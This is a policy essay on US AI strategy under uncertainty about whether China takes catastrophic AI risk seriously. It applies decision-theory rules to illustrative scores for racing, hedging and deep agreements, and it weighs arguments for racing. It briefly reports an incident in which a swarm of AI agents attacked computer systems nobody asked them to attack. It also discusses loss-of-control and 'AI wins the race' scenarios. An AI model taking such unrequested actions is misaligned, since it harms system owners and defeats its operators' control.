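# US AI policy when China's seriousness about catastrophic risk is uncertain

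## What would it mean for China to be serious about catastrophic AI risk?

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and each government treats the other as its main competitor in the field. Officials in both countries also acknowledge that AI carries serious risks. American policymakers have to decide how hard to compete, which dangers to negotiate over, and how much caution at home the competition allows. Many of the answers proposed in Washington start from a guess about what Chinese leaders want. If they want to reduce the danger, talks look worthwhile and they might match American restraint, but if they talk about safety mainly to slow a rival down, the same restraint would seem to give China an advantage. Outsiders cannot observe which guess is right, so the practical problem is to choose policies that do acceptably well either way.

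Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass harm through misuse, accident, or loss of human control. Misuse includes using a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they can no longer stop it. The term excludes problems such as biased hiring software and lost jobs. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run those models. Compute matters in the US-China rivalry because American firms design the best chips and the US government restricts their sale to China.

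### Belief, willingness to pay, capacity

People who ask whether China is "serious" about these dangers usually have several questions in mind at once, and the answers can differ.

One sense of seriousness is whether China's leaders believe the danger is real. They may believe in some risks but not others. For example, a leader can fear that terrorists will use a model to make a weapon, but not believe at all that humans could lose control of AI. Translation makes these beliefs harder to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a runaway system, a cyberattack or online speech that the Communist Party dislikes.

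Being serious also involves being willing to give up something of value to lower the risk. China's leaders might delay a powerful model, admit foreign inspectors to a data centre, or keep a useful system out of the armed forces. This willingness is a matter of degree. A government might accept a month's delay in return for a large cut in risk but refuse a year's. It also depends on what other countries do. Leaders who would slow down alongside the United States may have no intention of slowing down alone, so Chinese companies racing while American companies race is very weak evidence about whether China would join a mutual slowdown.

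Even a promise that Xi Jinping makes in good faith would reduce the risk only to the extent that the state can see what laboratories and military units are doing and stop them. Outsiders most often take this capacity for granted, assuming that a one-party state can make companies obey. The state does have strong powers over companies, and since 2023 regulators have required them to pass a security assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public. But those rules exempt in-house research and development, and a dangerous system could do harm before anyone sells access to it. Civilian regulators also have no obvious authority over military projects.

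### Two hypotheses, and the cases between them

Most of the American argument centers on two views of the Chinese leadership. One is that China is a sincere risk-reducer, whose leaders would give up some advantage to lower catastrophic AI risk if others did the same. The other is that China is an instrumental rival, whose leaders use AI safety talk mainly to gain time, status or restraint from others.

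The two hypotheses differ in whether China's leaders would make sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk, not necessarily in whether they believe the risk is real. A leader can be convinced that advanced AI might kill millions, conclude that the safest outcome is for China to develop it first, and therefore behave as an instrumental rival. Plenty of Americans reason this way about their own country. Officials who privately think the warnings are overblown might still keep an agreement faithfully because it requires no sacrifice or because they want something in return.

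Several mixed cases are at least as plausible as the pure ones. China's leaders may be worried about catastrophic risk while commercial rivalry, and local officials who want a national champion in their city, push Chinese companies to race. Beijing could then sign an agreement sincerely and a Chinese laboratory could break it, which would look to Washington just like cheating. The leadership may also be divided, with diplomats, security officials, economic planners and generals each wanting something different from AI. Or the leaders may be willing to make sacrifices for safety but certain that the Americans are not, and so act like rivals for as long as they believe that. These positions can also change, and a serious accident could change minds in Beijing within a week. The two hypotheses are best treated as the ends of a range. They are useful because a policy that does tolerably at both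 ends has a fair chance of doing tolerably in between. The case where Beijing cannot enforce an agreement needs separate attention, however, because good intentions do not help there.

### What Chinese officials have said

The evidence for sincerity begins with Xi's own statements. In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by asking how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions (Xi 2026, *Full text*). At the same event he announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). At the White House on 24 September he spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".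 *'Under human control'* (The Business Times 2026) contrasted this remark with Trump's long-standing opposition to guardrails. Xi used nearly the same words in Shenzhen two months later.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and Chinese authorities revised it a year later. The framework lists risks and suggested countermeasures, including the risks of losing human control and spreading knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is better evidence of belief in these risks than remarks at a summit, because specialists wrote it for domestic companies and regulators. But it is only guidance, and the document itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

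There is also evidence on the other side. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called on developers to slow down frontier work. On Monday the 14th, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Xinhua's English wording, in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Taken alone, the remark seems to dismiss the danger.

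The context weakens that reading. Besides warning about AI, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* had already called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo's wording in Chinese also fits this context. In 吴 and 曹's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026; roughly, "Foreign Ministry: spreading AI threat narratives is in no party's interest"), he objects to "threat narratives", a phrase that can cover the supposed threat from China as easily as the threat from machines. Although the Foreign Ministry was rebuking American warnings, the Associated Press noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main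 intelligence service, had recently published an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Like Beijing, Trump suspected that such warnings served the other side, and he dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### Why the statements do not settle the matter

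This is weak evidence of what China's leaders would sacrifice to reduce catastrophic risk, because none of it required them to give anything up. Xi attached no threshold, deadline or inspection to the phrase "human control". Founding an international organisation raises China's standing, which its leaders would want whether or not they sincerely wanted to reduce risk. The organisation would be better evidence if it adopted rules that bound China's own frontier developers. The September rebuke is equally weak evidence that China isn't serious, because a leadership that feared AI and was ready to bargain over it would still have resented an essay that proposed to keep its companies short of chips.

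Suppose an American official is 40 per cent confident that China sincerely wants to reduce catastrophic risk. She thinks a sincere leadership would make speeches about human control with probability 0.95, and an instrumental one with probability 0.90. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of those two numbers, about 1.06, and her confidence rises to 41 per cent. She then hears the Foreign Ministry's rebuke, which she would have expected with probability 0.80 from a sincere leadership and 0.95 from an instrumental one, and her confidence falls to 37 per cent. These inputs are invented and someone else would choose others, but her confidence will change little whenever she thinks both kinds of leadership are nearly as likely to make the statements.

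Conduct that requires a sacrifice can be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose Chinese leaders let foreign inspectors into a major data centre, and the official had put the chance of that at 30 per cent if they were sincere and 5 per cent if they were not. Seeing it happen would raise her estimate that they are sincere from 40 per cent to 80 per cent.

Refusals are harder to interpret than concessions. In the same September Associated Press report, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the obvious question from Beijing's side: if Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while it restricts China's access to compute, what would that cooperation consist of? If China rejects a particular American proposal, that may show that its leaders won't make sacrifices for safety. It may equally show that they think the terms are unfair, or that they expect to be the only ones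 making sacrifices.

### The contacts of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI more in 2026 than their public quarrels suggest. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Guo confirmed the agreement on 19 May but gave no date or agenda for the talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

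The dialogue began on 20 September in New York, during trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single closing sentence. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry later described the session as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the 2026 dialogue was new in that the people discussing AI risk were also bargaining over tariffs and farm goods. That makes it easier to trade a safety concession for something else and harder to tell afterwards why anyone made it.

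Xi's state visit to Washington on 24 September produced the year's first written commitments on AI. The American version appeared late on 25 September in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese version appeared the next day. ChinaTechNews, a trade site, quoted the relevant passages of both. They agree on substance, which is a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel through which each side can contact the other about AI incidents. The wording differs slightly, in that the American version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese version uses "AI" and promises it "in" November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese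 text does not use it. The discrepancy is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to check American accounts of what China has accepted against what China has published. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also announced a coming memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that nobody should have illusions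 about the differences between the countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes the Treasury's text, which describes the frequency of the year's summits as historic.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi proposed closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told NBC News that they both thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). His remarks support only a shared opinion with no content yet,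 although some outlets reported a deal, including BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned during the visit that regulation could hamper innovation.

The third account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Xinhua's report on the meeting mentions neither military AI nor guardrails. The omission is not a denial, since governments leave things out of such reports for many reasons. But Washington can't easily hold Beijing to an understanding that only the American side has described.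 Xinhua's report also doesn't record a session of the AI dialogue, though both governments had promised one for November. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

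## How can a policy be judged when China's intentions are unknown?

An American official has to recommend an AI policy before she knows China's intentions. Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options, offers several rules for choosing when she knows roughly which situations are possible but not which one she is in. Only some of these rules require her to assign a probability to each situation.

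The official from the earlier example, who is 40 per cent confident that China is a sincere risk-reducer, compares three policies. An unconditional race means building the most capable AI as fast as possible, whatever China does. An unverified deep agreement is a mutual promise to limit AI development as a whole, with no inspections or other way to detect cheating. A hedge means maintaining American strength, including the lead in chips, while tightening safety at home and offering China narrow agreements, each covering one defined danger or procedure. She scores each policy under each hypothesis, counting both the danger of catastrophe and America's position relative to China. The scores are illustrative, and higher is better.

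| Policy | Score if China is sincere | Score if China is instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional race | 40 | 60 |
| Unverified deep agreement | 90 | 10 |
| Hedge | 75 | 55 |

The deep agreement works very well if China keeps it and very badly if China signs it but goes on building in secret. Racing protects America against secret building, but it wastes the chance of a deal that a sincere Chinese leadership would have kept. The hedge is not the best policy in either case, but it comes fairly close in both.

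### Four rules for choosing

The least controversial rule is dominance, which eliminates a policy if another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. An official can apply it without estimating how likely China is to be sincere, so when it settles the choice, people who disagree about China can still agree on what to do. Here it eliminates nothing, since racing beats the hedge by 5 points against an instrumental rival and the deep agreement beats both if China is sincere. Dominance is also valid only if the choice of policy doesn't affect which hypothesis is true. Without that condition, a student could conclude that she shouldn't study because she would be happier not having studied whether she passes or fails, even though studying makes her more likely to pass.

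To compare policies by expected value, the official multiplies each score by the probability of the hypothesis it belongs to and adds the results. If *p* is the probability that China is sincere, the totals are:

- Race: 40*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 20*p*
- Deep agreement: 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 80*p*
- Hedge: 75*p* + 55(1 − *p*) = 55 + 20*p*

The hedge is the best policy when *p* is between 0.125 and 0.75, with racing better below that range and the deep agreement better above it. At the official's own estimate of 40 per cent, the hedge is worth 63, racing 52 and the deep agreement 42. The hedge would still be best if her estimate were off by 25 points in either direction. Without the hedge as an option, racing would be better below 0.5 and the deep agreement above it, so two colleagues who put the probability at 45 and 55 per cent would recommend opposite policies. Better information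 about Beijing would change her choice only if it moved her estimate below 0.125 or above 0.75. Official speeches will not do that, since they moved it by only a few points.

Some officials will refuse to name a probability. They can use the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 40 for racing, 10 for the deep agreement and 55 for the hedge, so they would choose the hedge. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, traces the rule to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed it for play against an intelligent opponent, and to Abraham Wald, who extended it to choices with no opponent. China fits neither case exactly. An instrumental rival would choose its moves to exploit American policy, but China's leaders don't decide whether to be an instrumental rival based on what would hurt Washington most.

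Another weakness of maximin, a technical one, is that adding the same number to every policy's score under one hypothesis can change which policy it selects. Suppose the official decides that outcomes with a sincere China are 20 points better whatever America does, because such a China is less dangerous in other ways. She adds 20 to every score in the sincere column. Racing now scores 60 under both hypotheses while the hedge's worst score is still 55, so under maximin she should race, although the gaps between the policies under each hypothesis have not changed.

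Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, avoids this problem because it uses only those gaps. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the one the official would have chosen had she known the truth. If China is sincere, the best score is 90, so the regret is 50 for racing, 15 for the hedge and zero for the deep agreement. If China is an instrumental rival, the best score is 60, so the regret is zero for racing, 5 for the hedge and 50 for the deep agreement. The largest regret is 50 for both racing and the deep agreement but 15 for the hedge, so an official who wants to minimize her largest regret chooses the hedge.

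Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules, but they can lead to different choices. Hansson gives the example of two methods for storing nuclear waste. The first scores −1 if the rock stays stable, −100 after a geological catastrophe and −100 after a human break-in. The second scores −20, −50 and −110 in the same three cases. The first method is better under maximin because its worst score is −100 rather than −110. The second is better under minimax regret because it is at most 19 points behind the best available method, while the first is 50 points behind after a geological catastrophe.

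Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy minimax regret selects. A campaign of sabotage against Chinese data centres, for example, might score 110 against an instrumental rival and −100 against a sincere China. Its largest regret would be 190, which rules it out. But it would raise the best attainable score against an instrumental rival from 60 to 110. That would lift the hedge's largest regret to 55 and leave racing's at 50, so minimax regret would now select racing.

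Policymakers may never learn China's true intentions, though the word "regret" suggests that they will. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends Savage's rule to cases where the chooser may see the outcome without learning which situation produced it. That could easily happen here, because if America raced, China's leadership might race in reply whether or not it took catastrophic risk seriously.

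### Testing a plan against many futures

The hedge wins under expected value, maximin and minimax regret, but that result depends heavily on the scores, and a real choice involves many more unknowns than Beijing's sincerity. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a method for such problems. The method is for "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad they would be.

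Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan rather than a forecast. Analysts build a computer model that can generate hundreds to millions of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They test the plan in these futures and look for the ones where it has high regret. Then they revise the plan to address those failures and search again. A plan is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures, including when people with different values score it. Such plans often include instructions to change course if particular evidence appears.

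Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They found no robust fixed strategy, then turned to strategies built around milestones. They settled on one they named Safety Valve and described the futures in which it still did worst.

Someone applying the method to China would vary Beijing's sincerity, its ability to enforce an agreement, the American lead in compute, the time it takes to detect cheating and the chance that a frontier model escapes control. The small table allows a rough version of the exercise. Suppose the search finds a future in which an instrumental China uses the talks to delay American chip controls and catches up in the meantime. The hedge's score against an instrumental rival drops from 55 to 30, and the other scores stay the same. For the official who is 40 per cent confident of sincerity, the hedge is now worth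 48 and racing is still worth 52, so she now recommends racing. Maximin also switches to racing, but the hedge still has the smallest maximum regret, at 30.

She could repair the hedge by insisting that the controls stay in place during the talks and tighten automatically if China misses a deadline. Suppose this raises the score against an instrumental rival back to 50. A sincere leadership would resent the terms, and false alarms would sometimes trigger penalties it didn't deserve, so the score there drops from 75 to 70. At 40 per cent confidence that China is sincere, the repaired hedge is worth 58, again the best of the three.

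Running a model many times can make an analysis look more thorough than it is. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most vulnerable when the futures it tests are not diverse enough, and that changing how factors relate to each other is harder to automate than changing the numbers. Those relationships are the hard part of modeling China, because nobody has a tested theory of how its leadership responds to export controls. If a model gets that response wrong, more runs will repeat the error.

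The common advice to prepare for challenging scenarios is sensible for the speed of AI progress but works less well for China's intentions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends such preparation partly because tools made for hard cases often work well in easier ones. But a policy designed for a hostile China can ruin a deal with a sincere one.

### Disputes over the scores

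People who agree about China may still choose different policies because they disagree about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response.

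Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show how much can depend on the scores given to each outcome. They begin with scores that an advocate of racing might give: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With these scores, racing is better whatever the rival does. They argue that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit and that winning may not bring domination, so they lower the score for mutual racing to 1 and for racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

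On their revised scores, however, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so restraint still fails the dominance test defined above. Their case depends more on the argument that one country's restraint makes its rival substantially less likely to race. If they are right, dominance reasoning does not apply, because the choice of policy affects what the rival does.

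The table is still useful when people disagree about scores, because the official can work out how wrong a score would have to be to change her choice. At 40 per cent confidence, the original hedge stays ahead of racing as long as it scores at least 37 against an instrumental rival, so her colleagues don't need to settle whether the true figure is 45 or 55.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether RAND's approach seems plausible only because people bring in probabilities it is supposed to do without. The objection has some force, since an analyst who leaves out a future in which Beijing voluntarily closes all its AI laboratories has judged how likely that future is. They also ask why anyone should settle for a policy that does well enough instead of looking for the best one by a standard that already rewards robustness. They look for an answer partly in voting theory,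 which seems promising for Washington's problem because people who disagree about China can still choose the same policy. A hawk who puts the probability that China is sincere at 15 per cent and a dove who puts it at 70 would both choose the original hedge, so it might survive a change of administration.

### Too weak to deter, too hostile to reassure

A hedge may combine the faults of racing and the deep agreement. Its chip controls and military AI programmes might convince a sincere leadership that America wants to hold China down, while its talks and delays fail to deter an instrumental one. Suppose such a hedge scores 45 with a sincere China and 30 with an instrumental one. No value of *p* gives it the highest expected value, because tossing a coin to choose between racing and the deep agreement would score better on average under both hypotheses, at 65 and 35. Minimax regret still favours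 the hedge over either of those policies, since its largest regret is 45 and theirs is 50, which is a good reason not to rely on minimax regret alone.

| Version of the hedge | Scores (sincere / instrumental) | Highest expected value when *p* is | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 / 55 | 0.125 to 0.75 | 15 |
| China exploits the talks | 75 / 30 | 0.46 to 0.57 | 30 |
| Repaired with automatic controls | 70 / 50 | 0.25 to 0.67 | 20 |
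| Fails both ways | 45 / 30 | never | 45 |

Defenders of hedging can reply that a hedge need not be a halfway point between hostility and trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes putting avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or restrict progress. This would be done partly by making America's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient. Better-defended data centres do not depend on China's goodwill, and they threaten nobody. But the strategy also includes developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which Beijing might find threatening.

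### Two hypotheses may be too few

The table leaves out the case where Beijing means to keep an agreement but cannot make its laboratories or military units comply. The repair described above could then backfire. If a Chinese company broke the rules, the American controls would tighten automatically, and Washington would be punishing the officials who were trying to enforce the deal. A better version might have the two governments confer before the controls tighten.

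The number of hypotheses matters even more to anyone who treats them as equally likely for lack of evidence. Hansson points out that the results then depend on how the person divides up the possibilities. For example, the chance of a dry day falls from a half to a third if she splits rain into light and heavy. An official who considers only whether China's leaders are sincere or insincere would give an unverified agreement an even chance of holding. She might then split sincere leaders into those who can enforce the agreement and those who cannot, and give each of the three cases a probability of one-third. Without learning anything new about China, she would have raised the probability of sincerity to two-thirds and lowered the chance that the agreement holds to one-third.

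Lempert and colleagues would rather include some implausible futures than leave out one that turns out to matter, since analysts can discard the implausible ones later. The list of policies may also be incomplete. Hansson describes "semi-closure" for such cases, which means choosing a reversible policy now and continuing to look for better ones. A hedge is easier to reverse than either extreme, because America could not easily regain a lead it had given away or withdraw a dangerous system it had rushed into use. But semi-closure is a poor choice if the best reversible option is much worse than the best option overall, and some critics think that is true of hedging on AI.

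### When one danger outweighs everything else

Those critics hold opposing views. Some believe that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will gain a lasting military lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." If so, anything short of an all-out race may let China gain that lead. If the hedge and the deep agreement each score −1,000 against an instrumental rival and the other scores stay the same, racing has the highest expected value unless the official is more than about 95 per cent confident that China is sincere. The hedge is never the best choice, because it does as badly as the deep agreement against an instrumental rival and gains less with a sincere China.

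Others think AI itself is the greater danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that unless the superpowers work together, the risk is that "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". Suppose that disaster follows if either country keeps pushing towards superintelligence. Racing and hedging then score −1,000 whatever China intends, and so does an agreement that China breaks. Only an agreement that China keeps avoids disaster. The deep agreement therefore never does worse than the other policies and does better if China complies, so the official should sign it even if she thinks China is probably lying.

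*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how harmful losing control of a superintelligence must be, relative to the benefit of winning safely, for a state to pause rather than race. Each of two states chooses to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a pausing state that wins has none. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. Whatever the rival does, racing is better if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, and pausing is better if it is more than about 8.9 times. Between those thresholds, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the upper threshold falls to about 5.9.

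The model makes the disadvantage of pausing look fairly small, since a state that pauses can still win. It also leaves out the middle option of continuing development with more attention to safety. Roussel and colleagues expect that option to be rational only in a "Goldilocks-zone", under very specific circumstances. This conjecture is a reason to doubt hedging, but they have not yet modeled it. Their game also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, so a state may be unsure whether its rival will pause but never has to work out how bad its rival thinks losing control would be.

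The belief that a lead would be decisive also weakens the case for racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control. If China expected to lose everything, it would have strong reasons to attack before America finished. Anyone who lowers the hedge's score to −1,000 because the lead is decisive must therefore also lower racing's score from 60.

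An official who takes both dangers seriously has to weigh them against each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing control and losing a decisive lead are equally bad and that nothing else in the table matters by comparison. Hedging instead of racing cuts the chance of losing control from 15 to 5 per cent. It also creates a 10 per cent chance of losing the lead if China is an instrumental rival, which she thinks is 60 per cent likely. Hedging therefore adds 6 points to the risk of losing the lead and takes 10 points off the risk of losing control, so she should hedge. If the hedge had a 20 per cent chance of losing the lead to such a rival, it would add 12 points and she should race. If she thinks America could recover from Chinese dominance but not from a loss of control, she can accept a larger risk to the lead before racing becomes the better choice.

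## Do the arguments for racing China depend on China being indifferent to AI risk?

Some of the American case for racing China would fail if China's leaders turned out to care about catastrophic AI risk. Much of the rest is about power rather than safety and would still hold, even though advocates of racing talk a good deal about Beijing's intentions.

The fullest version of the case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amodei has defended some of the same premises since *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). There he proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Military superiority would deter those adversaries, and a share in AI's benefits would draw other countries to the coalition. Combined with recent statements by American officials, these writings yield an argument with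 seven premises:

1. AI that does AI research will speed up progress, so a small lead could quickly become a large one.
2. A large enough lead would be decisive, both economically and militarily.
3. China could take the lead if American companies slowed down.
4. China would not slow down in return.
5. Chinese developers would take less care than American ones to keep their systems under control.
6. Even if they kept control, the Communist Party would use the technology to dominate other countries.
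7. Racing adds less danger than a Chinese lead would.

The conclusion is that the United States should build the most capable AI as fast as it can. Some people accept most of the list but not the conclusion. Amodei, for example, now wants American companies to slow down, but only as much as their lead allows.

Officials mostly assert the second premise. In September 2026 Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks gave similar warnings two days later (Quaggin, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes this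 reasoning, describes it as the belief that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins. These arguments don't depend on whether Xi Jinping worries about losing control of AI.

Only the fourth and fifth premises concern Beijing's attitude to catastrophic risk. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a sentence from Amodei's September essay that combines the fifth and sixth. Amodei wrote that projects linked to the Communist Party would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Only the first of these claims depends on China being careless.

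### "If we slow, they will not"

If China sincerely wants to reduce AI risk and can control its own laboratories, it would join a mutual slowdown, so the claim that it would not slow down is wrong in that case. It might still refuse to slow down if the United States did so alone. Evidence of China's sincerity therefore weakens the objection to a mutual slowdown much more than the objection to a unilateral one.

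The argument for racing also requires that an indifferent China could keep up its pace without American help. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a purely domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If half of China's progress came from American advances, a six-month American pause would shrink the US lead by roughly three months rather than six. A blog post, *America First*, notes that the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States, yet some of the same people also argue that Chinese progress depends on America's. If they are right about that dependence, the United States may have room to slow down by itself.

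Indifference can also come from doubting the technology. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models and winning by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. That strategy makes little sense for a government that expects superintelligence, since a two-year gap could then be decisive. Leaders who doubt superintelligence would see no reason to slow down for safety, but they would not be racing to build it either. In that respect they are less dangerous rivals than leaders who expect it and want it first. The same post estimates that safety rules would probably add 1 to 2 per cent to training costs, while America has ten times as much compute as China.

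The claim about carelessness depends on Chinese developers being less careful than American ones, and the American record makes that harder to show. The strongest evidence of danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. People inside China's AI industry take loss of control seriously, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). If China's leaders were sincere about the risk, they would give those people more support, but that would not immediately make Chinese laboratories safe.

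### A careful Communist Party with the strongest AI

Successful Chinese work on AI safety would not reassure people who fear Chinese domination, because the Party must be able to control a system before using it against anyone. If China's leaders fear runaway AI, spend heavily on preventing it, and succeed, they will have a very powerful system that does what they want.

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) argues that it could be dangerous even for the US and China to have equally capable AI, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and combine them with its larger industrial base. This argument does not depend on Chinese engineers being reckless.

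Aschenbrenner argues that sincerity might not help with a treaty either. Governments that take the risk from superintelligence seriously must also believe that superintelligence is coming, so they would see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would fear that the other might break the agreement and sprint, and he thinks this would make the agreement extremely unstable in a close race. This argument is harder for advocates of talks to answer than doubts about China's good faith, because better evidence of good faith does not address it. A reliable way to detect a sprint early would help, as would evidence that a few months' lead isn't decisive.

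Even if a Chinese lead would turn out badly, racing may not be the only way to prevent that. A Chinese leadership that sincerely worried about catastrophic risk might accept limits that kept either country from gaining a decisive advantage. To rule that out, an advocate of racing has to argue either that China would not slow down or, as Aschenbrenner claims, that the deal would break down. Fear of the Communist Party is therefore a reason to keep China from dominance even if the Party is careful about AI risk, but it justifies refusing all mutual limits only if one of those two claims is also true.

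Bauschard also asks what the United States needs to lead in. It might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the military argument needs a specific gap, such as China being able to launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could not detect or counter. Whether the gap lasted beyond the next model release would also matter. This is a fair demand, but Aschenbrenner has an answer to part of it. If AI starts to automate research, a lead in models could produce leads in the other fields. The argument then depends on how fast that happens and how soon factories and armies could use the results.

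### When uncertainty is enough

An official can also argue for staying ahead without any view of what Beijing wants, because a lead works as insurance against a bad outcome even if the official doesn't expect one.

In Bauschard's account, Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead. They could spend nine extra months on testing and still be three months ahead, even if China did not slow at all. If the lead is four months, the same delay would leave them five months behind. To make this calculation, the official has to estimate the lead, but not the probability that China is sincere.

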